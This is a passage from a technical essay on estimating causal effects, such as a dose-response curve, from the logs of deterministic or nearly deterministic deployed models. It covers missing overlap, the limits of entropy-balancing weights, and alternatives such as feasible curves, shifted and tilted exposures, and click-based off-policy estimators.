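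*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also mentions the philosophical difficulty of thinking about a case's outcome under one treatment when it was certain to get another. Software largely avoids this difficulty because an operator could overwrite the model's output for any case. The potential outcome therefore has a clear meaning, but the log contains no evidence about it.

### No other method of analysis recovers the effect

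The graph argument is about weights, but *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves a result that covers every method of analysis. The exposure is a performative prediction, such as a default score that determines an interest rate. In our notation, the prediction is A = f(X) and the outcome is Y = g(X, A) plus noise with mean zero. The target is M(x, a), the average outcome for cases with covariates x if they received the prediction a.

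M is identifiable if any function that satisfies the analyst's assumptions and agrees with M on the logged pairs (x, a) must also agree with M on all other pairs. By the theorem, M is not identifiable from the log when f is deterministic, more than one prediction is possible, and the outcome depends on the prediction.

The proof constructs a rival to M that ignores the prediction it is given:

h(x, a) = M(x, f(x))

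In the log, a always equals f(x), so h and M agree on every record, and no amount of data can distinguish them. If a new model gives some x a different prediction, a′, and this leads to a different average outcome, M changes with the prediction but h does not. At least one of them is therefore wrong about the new model.

In this set-up, X contains every common cause of prediction and outcome, the model affects the outcome only through its prediction, one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else, and the data are unlimited. Even so, missing overlap prevents identification unless the analyst can assume something about the form of g.

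A small change to the proof shows that the dose-response curve is equally out of reach. (This step is not in the paper.) For any number k, the function

M(x, a) + k · (a − f(x))

also agrees with M on every record, because the added term is zero there. Averaged over all cases, the added term changes the slope of the curve by k, so the log is compatible with any slope at all. Suppose that in the reply-length example the model sets length exactly equal to difficulty, both standardised, and ratings still follow 0.2A − X plus noise. The log then shows ratings of −0.8X plus noise. That is what one would see if length raised ratings by 0.2, if it had no effect, or if it raised them by 5 and difficulty lowered them by 5.8.

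Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested what happens when a model is fitted without overlap. They used a linear model to generate predictions from people's characteristics in American census data, then simulated outcomes that depended on both the characteristics and the predictions. With 200,000 training records, a regression on both inputs attributed the outcome entirely to the prediction. It fitted the training data but made large errors once a different predictor was deployed, no matter how weakly predictions affected outcomes. A regression on the characteristics alone did better, because its error was small when that effect was small.

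Some randomness in the policy does not guarantee overlap either. *Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders* (Puli, Perotte and Ranganath, 2021) studies the reverse of a deterministic policy, where the confounder is a function of the exposure. In genetics, for example, ancestry confounds the effect of gene variants on disease, and researchers compute ancestry from those same variants. Two people with identical variants can't have different values of the confounder, so again infinitely many regressions fit the data equally well.

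A lender could create the same problem with interest rates. Suppose it sorts applicants into three risk bands with base rates of 5%, 6% and 7%, then adds a random amount of up to 0.2 percentage points in either direction. The rates are partly random, but each rate occurs in only one band, so the log has no data on how often the riskiest applicants would default at 5%.

### A visible failure and an invisible one

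How entropy balancing responds to missing overlap depends on the shape of the policy. If the policy is linear, A = cX with c ≠ 0, no positive weights can meet the constraints, as in the earlier case of an exposure identical to a covariate. The weight concentrates on records close to the average, which reduces the covariance by removing the variation in the exposure, the only way the graph argument allows.

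The program by Vegetabile and colleagues returns weights even when overlap fails, so no error message alerts the analyst. If X is standard normal, c is 1 and the cap on the multipliers is 100, then by direct calculation weighting reduces the variance of the exposure from 1 to 0.005. The covariance between exposure and covariate is also 0.005, which looks like success, and the effective sample size is still 10% of the log, or 100,000 out of a million records. But the weighted correlation is still exactly 1, which the analyst can see by dividing the covariance by the weighted standard deviations, not the original ones. Comparing the variances before and after weighting, as Vegetabile and colleagues recommend, also reveals the problem.

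Now let A = X², with X distributed symmetrically about zero. X might measure how formal a request is, from very casual to very formal, and A the length of the reply, which is longest at both extremes. The covariance between X and X² is the average of X³, which is zero by symmetry. Equal weights therefore satisfy the constraints, and entropy balancing returns them. The correlation is zero, the means and variances are unchanged, and the effective sample size is N. Yet there is no overlap, because every request of a given formality received a reply of the same length.

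Comparing the raw and weighted curves also fails to detect the confounding. Suppose users give lower ratings at both extremes of formality, X, and length has no effect, so ratings are −X² plus noise. The raw slope of rating on length is −1. With equal weights, the weighted slope is also −1, so the check shows no gap even though the whole relation is due to confounding.

Balancing higher powers of the exposure, which solved the earlier example with three reply lengths, does not help here, because every power of A is an even function of X and has zero covariance with X. X also passes the pseudo-outcome test, because its average is zero at every reply length. Adding X² to the covariate terms does help. The exposure then equals one of the balanced terms, and the solver fails as it did with the linear policy. An analyst who follows the advice to balance two or three moments of each continuous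 covariate would therefore catch this policy.

Balancing only the inputs and their powers would miss a policy that multiplies two inputs. If X₁ and X₂ are independent and symmetric about zero, the exposure A = X₁X₂ is uncorrelated with both inputs and all their powers. Only a term for the product would reveal the dependence. Tübbicke allows such interaction terms, but a model with many inputs has too many products to list, and its policy may not depend on any of them in a simple way.

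The criterion D of Huling and colleagues doesn't depend on a list. Suppose X takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and A = X². Calculated directly from their definition, D is 0.099 with equal weights, and the best possible weights reduce it only to 0.092. In the example with three reply lengths, where every kind of question had some replies of each length, weighting reduced D to zero. A value that weighting barely reduces therefore points to missing overlap. In a real log D never reaches exactly zero, so the analyst would need to compare it with its value in a copy of the log with shuffled exposures.

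A simpler test of overlap is to predict the exposure from the recorded inputs with a flexible model. If the predictions explain nearly all of the exposure's variance in held-out records, there is little overlap, even if the balance statistics look good. Unlike those statistics, this test does not use the weights.

### When the policy is almost deterministic

Most policies with some randomness lie between these extremes. The normal example shows how quickly the weights deteriorate as the correlation r between length and difficulty rises. The table uses the earlier formulas, which hold in the limit of a very large log.

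| Correlation r | Effective sample, means and covariance fixed | Standard deviation of difficulty after weighting | Effective sample, variances fixed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 84% | 0.92 | 71% |
| 0.49 | 76% | 0.87 | 26% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 0.71 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 0.44 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 0.14 | 0% |

When the weights fix only the means and the covariance, the effective sample shrinks gradually, but so does the range of cases the estimate covers. At r = 0.99, about 95% of the weight is on tasks within 0.28 standard deviations of average difficulty, and reply lengths are confined to an equally narrow range. As r approaches 1, the weighted variances of difficulty and reply length approach zero, as the graph argument requires.

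Requiring the weights to preserve the variances as well rules out this solution. The ideal weights are then the stabilised weights, whose variance is infinite when r is 0.5 or more. As the log grows, it will contain rarer combinations of length and difficulty with even larger weights, so the effective sample keeps falling as a share of the log. The theorem by Huling and colleagues on how fast the estimated curve converges assumes that the ideal weights have a finite mean square, so it doesn't apply to the normal example when r is 0.5 or more.

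With real data, the solver may find no solution. If the weights make A and X uncorrelated and keep both variances at 1, the weighted average of (A − X)² must be 2, so at least one record must have A and X differing by 1.41 or more. At r = 0.9, that gap is 3.2 standard deviations of the difference, and about one record in 640 qualifies. A large log would contain enough such records, but they would have to carry much of the weight. At r = 0.99, the gap is 10 standard deviations, and no log anyone could collect would contain such a record. Preserving the variances therefore makes severe overlap problems visible.

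The reported effective sample size is a less reliable warning because it can be larger in an actual log than in the table. When only the means and covariance are fixed at r = 0.99, the limit of 2% depends mainly on records in which A − X is about 14 standard deviations from zero. These records would have enormous weights, but none will appear, so the effective sample size calculated from a log of a million records would be several times larger than that limit.

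Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found in simulations that slight noise in the predictions was enough for a regression to recover the effect. This is consistent with the table because their regression had 200,000 records and assumed, correctly, that the outcome was linear. In the reply-length example at r = 0.99, a linear regression on length and difficulty with as many records would estimate the slope of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.016. The regression would estimate the slope from small random differences in length between tasks of similar difficulty, and would assume that the same slope applies everywhere. If very long replies to easy tasks had a different effect, the log would contain almost no records that could correct the estimate.

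### Better policies leave less overlap

Operators usually try to make a deployed model less random. Suppose the length of a reply is the sum of a part that depends on the inputs, with a standard deviation of 1, and random noise. If the noise also has a standard deviation of 1, the weights that fix means and covariance leave an effective sample of 50%. This falls to 20% if the operator halves the noise, and to 1% if the operator cuts it to a tenth.

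A more accurate model can have the same effect even if nobody deliberately reduces the noise. As its estimates improve, it can distinguish cases that an earlier version treated alike, so the inputs explain more of the variation in its behaviour. Suppose a recommender like the one Merkov and colleagues simulated made 10% of its choices at random, and its operator lowered that share to 1% to avoid showing users poor items. The largest weights would grow about tenfold.

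Randomness also has drawbacks for the people affected, as at Pinterest, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulations keep lenders from assigning interest rates at random to learn their effect on repayment. Overlap is therefore less likely in the logs of decisions where experimentation is less acceptable.

A policy that is random for most choices may still follow fixed rules for some. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) reports that overlap failures are common in real systems because deployed policies often enforce eligibility rules or safety constraints. Clinical guidelines can exclude a treatment for some patients, and an advertising system may show certain ads only when set criteria are met. Researchers who evaluate new policies on old logs call this lack of overlap deficient support. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) treats a fully deterministic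 policy as the extreme case of deficient support.

Weighting formulas can return a number even when the log contains no relevant evidence. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a log containing only actions the new policy would never take. Inverse-propensity weighting then gives every record zero weight, so the new policy's estimated value is zero. If the outcome is a click, that estimate looks like a finding that nobody would click. A dose-response curve can mislead in a similar way. If a safety rule prevents long replies to medical questions, the weighted average for long replies describes only the other questions, but the number doesn't show that medical questions are missing.

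### More covariates, less overlap

Removing covariates makes the weights easier to compute, but it can bring back the confounding the weights were meant to remove. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) explains that including more covariates makes it less likely that a confounder is missing, but also makes it easier to predict from the covariates who gets which treatment.

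They work out how demanding overlap becomes for a binary treatment. Suppose that half of the cases are treated, that every case had a probability of treatment between 10% and 90%, and that the covariates are independent with a variance of 1 in each group. The average difference between the groups' covariate means can then be at most 2.67/√p standard deviations, where p is the number of covariates. This limit is 0.27 with 100 covariates and 0.027 with 10,000. Unless the covariates are strongly correlated, a treatment rule that uses thousands of them can therefore maintain overlap only if the two groups are almost balanced on the average covariate.

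The same overlap condition implies that no classifier can predict the treatment from the covariates with more than 90% accuracy. A deterministic model is a classifier that predicts its own decisions with 100% accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues show that even if the best classifier were right only 99% of the time, at most 10% of cases could have treatment probabilities between 10% and 90%.

When the model is deterministic, adjusting for all of its inputs rules out unrecorded confounding of its choice but also rules out overlap, because those inputs fully determine the choice.

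Suppose two independent inputs with variance 1 determine reply length exactly, as A = (X₁ + X₂)/√2, and ratings are 0.2A − X₁ − 0.5X₂ plus noise. No weights can balance both inputs. If the analyst drops X₂, the correlation between length and X₁ is about 0.71, the solver succeeds, and the effective sample is 50%. But the weighted slope is −0.51, when the true slope is 0.2. The raw slope is −0.86, so weighting moves the estimate in the right direction but leaves it with the wrong sign. The variation in length that now looks random all comes from X₂, which also lowers ratings. Replacing an input with broad categories has a similar effect, since length then varies within a category only because the input does.

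Ring and Schomaker describe removing covariates as a trade between bias from poor overlap and bias from confounding. Instrumental variables are an exception, because removing them does not introduce confounding. If X₂ had no effect of its own on ratings, for example, dropping it would give the correct slope of 0.2. Deployed models may have few instruments among their inputs, since developers tend to choose inputs that predict the outcome. D'Amour and colleagues suggest developing more general methods that remove information about treatment without introducing confounding.

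### Does imperfect compliance restore overlap?

Ring and Schomaker argue that exact overlap failures are extremely rare. They reason that if a research question makes sense, the treatment it asks about must be possible for the people concerned. Even if a law or medical guideline forbids the treatment, someone will occasionally fail to comply, so the probability may be very low but is not zero.

This argument applies to software when the exposure is something a person does with the model's output, such as a loan officer's decision to follow or overrule a scorecard. Rare exceptions can be useful in a large log. Suppose two kinds of case are equally common, the model recommends a different action for each, and staff do the opposite in a random 0.1% of cases. The stabilised weights then give an effective sample of about 4,000 from a million records.

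But people seldom overrule a model at random. If they act on information missing from the log, like the court judgments in the earlier lending example, their overrides create overlap but also introduce confounding. The weights would make this confounding worse, because each of these rare records would count 500 times as much as an average one.

The argument doesn't apply when the exposure is the program's own output, such as a score or the position of a pin. Staff who ignore a score don't change it. A deterministic program has no equivalent of non-compliance, so for a given input every output but one has probability zero. Faults can produce exceptions, but these may also depend on the case. For example, a time limit that cuts replies short will mostly affect difficult requests.

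An operator who still has the old model can check which situation applies by rerunning it on a sample of logged inputs. If the outputs always match the log, the policy was deterministic for those inputs. If some differ, the cause might be deliberate randomness, a fault, a manual override or an input missing from the log.

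## What can still be estimated when overlap is partial?

If the old model's behaviour was partly random, its log covers some exposure levels for some kinds of case. An analyst can find out which ones and then choose a causal question that involves only those.

In an invented example, an operator is considering longer replies and has a log of two equally common kinds of request. Within each kind, reply length varies at random because the model samples its text, and the logarithm of length is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. The kind of request is the only confounder.

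| | Quick questions | Analytical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Median reply | 200 words | 1,500 words |
| Range of 95% of replies | 111–360 words | 833–2,700 words |
| Average rating | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Effect of a 10% longer reply on the rating | −0.01 | +0.05 |

Making every reply 10% longer would therefore raise the average rating by 0.02, from 4.15 to 4.17. A regression of ratings on log length that doesn't adjust for the type of request predicts a fall of 0.02, because the long replies went to requests that get lower ratings regardless of reply length.

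The log has enough data to correct this error for a 10% increase, but not to estimate what would happen if every reply had 2,000 words. A 250-word answer to a quick question would grow to 275 words, and the log has many quick questions with answers of about that length. A 2,000-word answer to a quick question lies 7.7 standard deviations above the median. Even a log of a million records would almost certainly contain no answers over 1,000 words to quick questions.

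### Finding where the support ends

With two kinds of request, a histogram would reveal the problem. With many covariates, the analyst needs a summary. A fixed minimum for the density p(a | x) works badly, because the density's scale depends on the units. Bao and Schomaker (2025), in *Feasible Dose–Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations*, use a region that adapts to each kind of case. For covariates x, let S(x) be the highest-density region, which collects the most likely exposures until they make up a chosen share of the total, such as 95%. The non-overlap ratio is the share of cases for which level a lies outside this region:

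τ(a) = P(a ∉ S(X))

The ratio ranges from near 0%, when almost every kind of case commonly received exposure level a, to near 100%, when almost none did. In the invented log, it is 50% at 200 words and at 2,000 words, and 100% at 500 words. It never falls below 50%, so no point on the ordinary dose-response curve has support from the whole log.

The ratio does not account for the size of the log. By definition, 5% of records lie outside their own 95% region, which is 50,000 records in a log of a million. An exposure can therefore count as unsupported for a kind of case even though the log contains plenty of examples. The ratio is also uninformative for a policy that draws its exposure uniformly, because no level is more likely than any other.

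Ring and Schomaker count nearby records instead. For each case, they take its covariates and the exposure it would receive under the proposed change, and add up the logged records around that point:

effective data pointsᵢ = Σⱼ K(distance from record j to the new point for case i)

The kernel K equals 1 at distance zero and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. As a rule of thumb, a record counts as half if it differs by one standard deviation in a covariate or by half a standard deviation in the exposure. A box plot of the counts shows how many cases have little support. The method doesn't need outcomes or a fitted model, and it works for any proposed change.

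Suppose the invented log has 1,000 quick questions, and records of one kind of question provide no information about the other kind. The log then has about 820 effective data points for estimating the effect of making a median-length answer 10% longer, compared with 0.09 for extending the same answer to 2,000 words.

The rule of thumb is less reliable for large logs and nearly deterministic policies. With 500,000 quick questions, the count at 2,000 words rises to 43, although the longest logged answer would have only about 800 words. In a log where reply length always equals task difficulty, both standardised, a task of average difficulty would have 288 effective data points per 1,000 records at a length half a standard deviation above the only length it ever receives. These figures are direct calculations. The kernel's width is an assumption about how far the analyst can extrapolate, and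 for a deployed model it should be narrow in the covariates. With many covariates, the count can also be too low, because a record that matches on all but one of them may add almost nothing to it.

### Effective sample size as an advance warning

Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested whether effective sample size can predict errors in offline estimates before the true values are known. The benchmark covers rules that treat a fixed fraction of a population, choosing the cases with the highest predicted benefit. Li simulated logging policies on five datasets and compared each estimate of a rule's value with a reference value.

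With the true probabilities, the effective sample size depended more on how well the old policy agreed with the new rule than on how random the old policy was. In the least random logs, when the old policy used the same score as the new rule, the median effective sample size was 56% of the log, and inverse-propensity weighting had an error above 10% in 8% of settings. When the old policy used an unrelated score, the figures were 19% and 32%. Across all 540 settings, when a setting with a large error was paired with one without, the setting with the large error had the lower effective sample size in 85% of pairs, compared with 83% in a new set of simulations.

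The warning worked much less well within a single log, which is what an operator usually has. When Li compared 12 targets within each log, the median correlation between effective sample size and error was only −0.11, and the correlation had the expected sign in 58% of logs. Li's cut-off did not transfer to new simulations either. In one set, 52% of the settings below the cut-off had large errors, compared with 7% of the others. In another set, with about 5,000 records per log, no setting had a large error.

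Estimating the probabilities harmed inverse-propensity weighting more than anything else Li tested. Its error exceeded 10% in 6% of settings with the true probabilities and in 37–63% with estimated ones, depending on how Li estimated them. Poor estimates can even reverse the warning. When Li replaced the true probabilities with the overall treatment rate, the 85% fell to 5%. Nearly constant probabilities give nearly constant weights, so the effective sample size reflects only how often the old policy chose the new rule's action. Li studied binary actions and did not test balancing weights. But equal weights had the same fault in the earlier example where length was the square of formality, because they gave a full effective sample even though there was no overlap. A high effective sample size is therefore reassuring only if the balance and overlap tests also pass, though a low one is still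 a reason to distrust an estimate.

### Setting a level only where the log supports it

Trimming drops the cases for which a level is unsupported. The trimmed dose-response curve is

E[Y(a) | a ∈ S(X)]

The trimmed curve needs support for level a only among the cases it keeps, so it is defined wherever τ(a) is below 1. However, it gives no information about the dropped cases, and the population changes along the curve. In the invented log, the trimmed curve is 4.40 at 200 words, where it covers only quick questions, and 4.05 at 2,000 words, where it covers only analytical ones. The difference comes almost entirely from this change in population. Longer replies raise the ratings of analytical questions, but someone who compared the two points would conclude that long replies lower ratings.

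Estimating a separate curve for each group avoids that comparison. In *Heterogeneous Responses to Continuous Treatments*, Cerqua, Di Stefano and Mattera (2026) estimate one curve per cluster of cases, which requires overlap only within each cluster. They simulated 800 cases in four clusters that received different ranges of exposure and responded differently. The true average curve was flat, but two standard methods, including the independence weights of Huling and colleagues, produced curved ones when applied to the pooled data. When the clusters were known, the same methods recovered the right curve within each one. When the clusters are unknown, the procedure finds them partly from the outcomes, so an analyst can no longer choose the weights before seeing the results.

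Bao and Schomaker prefer to keep every case and change what happens to some of them. Their feasible dose-response curve gives each case level a if its region S(x) contains a, and otherwise the nearest level that the region does contain. If s(a, x) stands for that level, the curve is

E[Y(s(a, X))]

Each case needs support only at the level it is assigned. If the operator aims for 2,000 words, analytical questions get 2,000 and quick questions get 360, the top of their range. The estimated average rating is then 4.19, slightly above the current 4.15. This estimate is usable for a policy of writing up to 2,000 words where the model's past behaviour allows it, but it gives no information about 2,000-word answers to quick questions. Above 2,700 words the curve is flat because both kinds of request have reached the top of their ranges. The horizontal axis shows the target length rather than the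 actual length, so the flat section does not mean that extra words stop affecting ratings.

### What the feasible curve did in simulations and an HIV trial

Bao and Schomaker tested the curve in three groups of simulations, each with 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases. In the first group, the confounder and the exposure were normally distributed. When the outcome was linear in the exposure, the ordinary and feasible curves both had little error, because a correct straight line extrapolates well. When the outcome was sinusoidal or logarithmic, errors grew at the extremes of the exposure, and the feasible curve had the smallest errors. The trimmed curve varied a lot even when the outcome was linear.

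In the second group, a binary confounder split the population in half. When the halves received different ranges of exposure, the non-overlap ratio rose to 50% at the extremes, and the feasible curve again had less error than the ordinary one. When the ranges were similar, the feasible curve did no worse than the ordinary one. The third group imitated a drug trial in which no concentration could fall below 0.2 mg/L. The ordinary curve rose steeply near zero, at concentrations no patient could have, and the feasible curve did not.

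These comparisons favour the feasible curve in one respect, because Bao and Schomaker measured each estimate against its own target, and the feasible target leaves out the hardest part of the original question. The feasible curve's smaller errors show that the new question is easier to answer, but the analyst still has to decide whether it is the right one.

The CHAPAS-3 trial enrolled children with HIV in Zambia and Uganda, of whom 125 took the drug efavirenz. Bao and Schomaker analysed the 83 with complete data at week 36. The exposure was the drug's concentration in the blood 12 hours after a dose, and the outcome was a viral load above 100 copies per millilitre. Between about 1 and 3.5 mg/L, the non-overlap ratio was close to zero and the feasible and ordinary curves were similar. Outside that range, the ratio rose, the two curves separated, and the trimmed curve became unstable. The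 result held whether the regions contained 90%, 95% or 99% of exposures.

Ring and Schomaker had examined 58 children from the same trial with their kernel method, which can also show who lacks support. At 1 mg/L, the lower end of the usual target range, only four children had fewer than 4 effective data points. Three of them were the only children who had not taken the drug as prescribed. Changing the target concentration would not have helped these three, so the options were to exclude them, collect more data or stop adjusting for adherence. When Ring and Schomaker also distinguished children by how fast they metabolise the drug, slow metabolisers had almost no support at 1 mg/L, because the drug stays in their blood too long for the concentration to fall that low within 12 hours.

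Standard theory also does not guarantee that bootstrap intervals for the feasible curve are valid, because the analyst uses the same data to estimate the regions S(x) and the outcomes. In Bao and Schomaker's simulations, the intervals had close to nominal coverage where support was good and were less reliable elsewhere.

### Shifting what each case received

A modified treatment policy starts from the exposure each case actually received and changes it by a rule q. The target is the average outcome under the changed exposures:

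E[Y(q(X, A))], for example with q(X, A) = A + d

Making each reply 10% longer adds d = 0.095 to its log length. Jiang and Huling (2023), in *Modified treatment policy effect estimation with weighted energy distance*, give the example of lowering every patient's ventilator power by 2 joules a minute. Overlap requires that whenever the log can contain a case with covariates x and exposure a, it can also contain one with covariates x and the shifted exposure q(x, a), so no case needs support at an exposure far from its own.

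In the invented log, 6% of the lengthened replies would fall outside the 95% region for their kind, hardly more than the 5% already outside it. The ideal weight for each record is p(a − d | x) / p(a | x), and the effective sample size falls as the change grows:

| Change in every reply | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 10% longer | 90% of the log |
| 20% longer | 69% |
| 50% longer | 16% |
| Twice as long | 0.5% |

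If individual ratings vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1, the 10% change has an estimated effect of 0.02, with a standard error of about 0.01 from 1,000 records or 0.001 from 100,000. In exchange for this precision, the operator learns only whether to lengthen replies a little, not which length is best or whether a second 10% increase would also help.

Even a small shift can leave the log's support. Suppose the old model cut off answers to quick questions at 300 words. Lengthening any answer above 273 words by 10% would then take it past the limit, where the log has no comparable answers. In Ring and Schomaker's simulations, with 350 cases and one binary confounder, estimates of a plain shift became inaccurate once it moved cases beyond the observed data. Estimates of a conditional shift, which leaves a case alone if the change would take it outside its group's range,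 stayed within the confidence limits even when the groups' exposures did not overlap at all. But a large conditional shift changes almost no cases, so good support may only mean that the shift does very little.

### Tilting the exposure towards higher values

Schindl, Shen and Kennedy (2024), in *Incremental effects for continuous exposures*, avoid the edge problem by making higher exposures more likely without creating new ones. They multiply the density of the exposure by exp(d·a) and rescale it:

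p_d(a | x) = exp(d·a) p(a | x) / ∫ exp(d·t) p(t | x) dt

The incremental effect compares the average outcome under this tilted density with the current average. The tilted density is zero wherever the current density is zero, so the effect is identifiable without any overlap condition. Estimating it well still requires enough records near the end of the range that the tilt shifts exposures toward. For an exposure between 0 and 1, Schindl and colleagues show that when d is large, the best possible precision corresponds to about n/d records rather than n.

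Tilting a normal density moves its mean by d times its variance and leaves its shape unchanged. In the invented log, a tilt of d = 1.06 in log length therefore has the same effect as making every reply 10% longer, and both raise the average rating by 0.02. The two changes differ if the old model stopped at 300 words, because the tilt then makes replies just below the limit more common and creates none above it.

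The drawback is that d is hard to translate into an instruction, and the same d changes different cases by different amounts. If the standard deviation for analytical questions were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the same tilt would lengthen those replies by only 1%. Where the old model had no randomness, the tilt changes nothing, so an estimated effect of zero is no evidence about the effect of length.

Schindl and colleagues applied the method to political advertising in 16,265 American ZIP codes, where the distribution of the number of advertisements has gaps. Raising d from 0 to 5 increased the estimated average contribution per person from about $2.00 to $2.20, and most of the increase occurred below d = 1. Tilting towards fewer advertisements had a larger effect, reducing contributions.

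### Adding up local slopes

Zhang, Chen and Giessing (2024), in *Nonparametric Inference on Dose-Response Curves Without the Positivity Condition*, keep the original dose-response curve as the target and replace overlap with an assumption about slopes. Let μ(a, x) be the average outcome among cases with exposure a and covariates x. They first estimate the slope at each exposure level from the cases that received it:

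θ(a) = E[∂μ(a, X)/∂a | A = a]

They then start from each case's own exposure and add up the slopes on the way to the target level:

E[Y(a)] = E[Y] + E[∫ θ(t) dt], with the integral running from A to a

The exposure must still vary somewhat among cases with the same covariates. The new assumption is that the cases that received a given exposure level have the same average slope at that level as the whole population would. This holds if the outcome is the sum of an effect of the exposure and an effect of the covariates. In Zhang and colleagues' main simulation, which meets this condition, exposures ranged from −1.3 to 1.3, but cases with the same covariates received exposures only within a window 0.6 wide. Ordinary regression adjustment was unstable outside these windows, while the sum of local slopes remains consistent there.

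The invented log violates the assumption because answer length affects ratings differently for the two kinds of request. The slope comes only from quick questions around 200 words, and only from analytical ones around 1,500 words. The method's estimate of the change from 200 to 2,000 words therefore includes gains for quick questions that only analytical ones would get. It estimates an average rating of about 4.51 at 2,000 words, but the true figure would be 4.10 if the effects in the table continued to that length. The log can't reveal this error because it has no quick questions with answers that long.

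For the 10% question, the analyst can average the local slopes over the log as it stands and multiply by 0.095, which gives the correct answer of 0.02. The analyst doesn't have to assume that the two kinds of case respond alike, because each slope is applied only to the cases it was estimated from.

### Entropy-balancing weights for a shifted exposure

The usual entropy-balancing weights are unsuitable for any of these new questions. Vegetabile and colleagues define the weights so that they roughly preserve the exposure's distribution and remove its relation to the covariates. In the invented log, the weights would have to give both kinds of request the same average log length, equivalent to about 550 words, which neither kind normally receives. The effective sample size would be about 0.001% of a very large log.

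To estimate the effect of a shift, the weights should leave the relation between covariates and exposure in place and move the exposure. The analyst makes a copy of the log, lengthens every reply in it by 10%, and computes the averages of chosen functions h of the covariates and the exposure. No outcomes are needed for this. The weights on the original log must then reproduce those averages:

Σᵢ wᵢ h(Xᵢ, Aᵢ) = (1/N) Σᵢ h(Xᵢ, q(Xᵢ, Aᵢ))

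The rest of the balancing problem stays the same. Jiang and Huling justify the shifted copy as the target by splitting the error of a weighted estimate into random error and confounding error. The confounding error depends on the difference between the weighted log and the shifted copy, and is zero if the average outcome is a linear combination of the functions h.

In the invented log, balancing the kind of request, the logarithm of reply length and their product is enough. A reply 50% longer than the median for its kind then counts about 1.46 times as much as an average record, and a reply half the median length counts about 0.46 times as much. The weighted average rating is 4.17, which gives the correct effect of 0.02, whereas the raw regression gave −0.02. The check for confounding therefore also works for this narrower question.

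A simpler set of constraints gives incremental effects. If the weights must preserve the whole distribution of the covariates and raise only the overall average exposure, the solution with the lowest relative entropy is exp(d·A) / E[exp(d·A) | X]. This is exactly the weight that Schindl and colleagues use for a tilt. Balancing the product of length and kind as well forces each kind of request to shift by its own 10%. (The altered constraints and this link are inferences from the definitions.)

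Jiang and Huling wrote that no balancing weights yet existed for modified treatment policies, and they introduced some. Their weights minimise the energy distance, a measure computed from the distances between pairs of records, so they are related to the independence weights rather than to entropy-balancing weights. An entropy-balancing version is best treated as a proposal. The energy distance would still be useful with it, because Jiang and Huling also use that distance to test how large a shift a dataset can support, whichever method produced the weights.

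## What can be done when the deployed model was deterministic?

In a deterministic model's log, identical cases always received the same exposure, so the missing variation has to come from somewhere else. Users and staff act partly at random after the model has produced its output. Other models, or the same model on the far side of a threshold, may have treated similar cases differently. An operator can also start to randomise. Each source rests on its own assumptions, which determine how much work is left for entropy-balancing weights. (No published study appears to have tried the weights in these settings, so their role here is an inference.)

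### Clicks as a source of randomness

A shop may always show the same ranking to the same user, but it can't know in advance what the user will click. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* proposes an estimator that relies on this uncertainty instead of randomness in the policy. The paper's toy example has one kind of user and three items, which the shop can rank in six ways:

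| Order of items | Old policy | New policy | Weight for the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 100% | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0% | 30% | undefined |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0% | 30% | undefined |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0% | 10% | undefined |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0% | 20% | undefined |

Five of the six rankings never appear in the log, so their inverse-propensity weights are undefined. The new policy would choose one of those five 90% of the time.

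The click-based estimator weights items instead of rankings. It divides the chance that a user clicks an item under the new policy by the chance under the old one:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click, old policy | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Chance of a click, new policy | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Weight | 0.69 | 0.78 | 2.40 |

Let Cᵢ(b) be 1 if user i clicked item b and 0 otherwise, and let Rᵢ(b) be what followed the click, such as the amount spent. The estimated value of the new policy is

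(1/n) Σᵢ Σ_b [p_new(b | Xᵢ) / p_old(b | Xᵢ)] · Cᵢ(b) · Rᵢ(b)

Suppose that clicks on the three items lead to average spending of $10, $20 and $30. The old policy then earns $24.00 per user, and the new one would earn $27.70. The click-based weights also give $27.70, but weighting whole rankings gives $2.40 because it counts the unsupported rankings as worth nothing.

The estimator is unbiased if every item that users might click under the new policy had some chance of a click under the old one, and if the average of R depends only on the user and the item, not on the rest of the ranking. The second condition would fail if only keen buyers click items far down the page, since moving an item up would then attract people who spend less.

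In simulations with 1,000 records and a fully deterministic old policy, the estimator had a lower mean squared error than three established methods, which never detected that the new policy was better than the old one. The estimator also did best on KuaiRec, a set of records from a video app, but its bias was noticeable because the old policy had never shown some videos that the new policy would show.

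The click probabilities are hard to obtain because the toy log contains clicks for only one ranking. The probabilities for the other five have to come from a model of how people click. In the simulations, a small neural network learned them from the log with little additional bias, because different users had seen different rankings and what it learned from some users carried over to others. The earlier non-identifiability result therefore still applies, but to clicks rather than spending. If the outcome is the click itself, R is always 1 and the estimator on average returns the click model's prediction. Clicks were easier to model in the KuaiRec test, because the experimenters simulated clicks that depended on the user and the video but not on the video's position.

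Entropy balancing could help with R. Whether a user clicks is partly random, so the users who clicked an item overlap in characteristics with those who saw it and didn't click. Weights for a binary exposure could make the clickers resemble everyone who saw the item, at least on recorded covariates. The weights can't be used to estimate click rates for rankings that nobody has seen.

A decision by staff can serve the same purpose as a click. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that if a prediction affects the outcome only through a later decision, randomness in that decision is enough to identify the effect. The weights could then balance the covariates against the decision, provided the log records whatever else the staff knew. Noise in the model's inputs can also supply useful variation. Two students of equal ability may get different exam scores by luck and so receive different predictions,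 and an analyst who knows how noisy the exam is can use that difference. Balancing the exam score would not work, because the score determines the prediction.

### Comparing versions and domains

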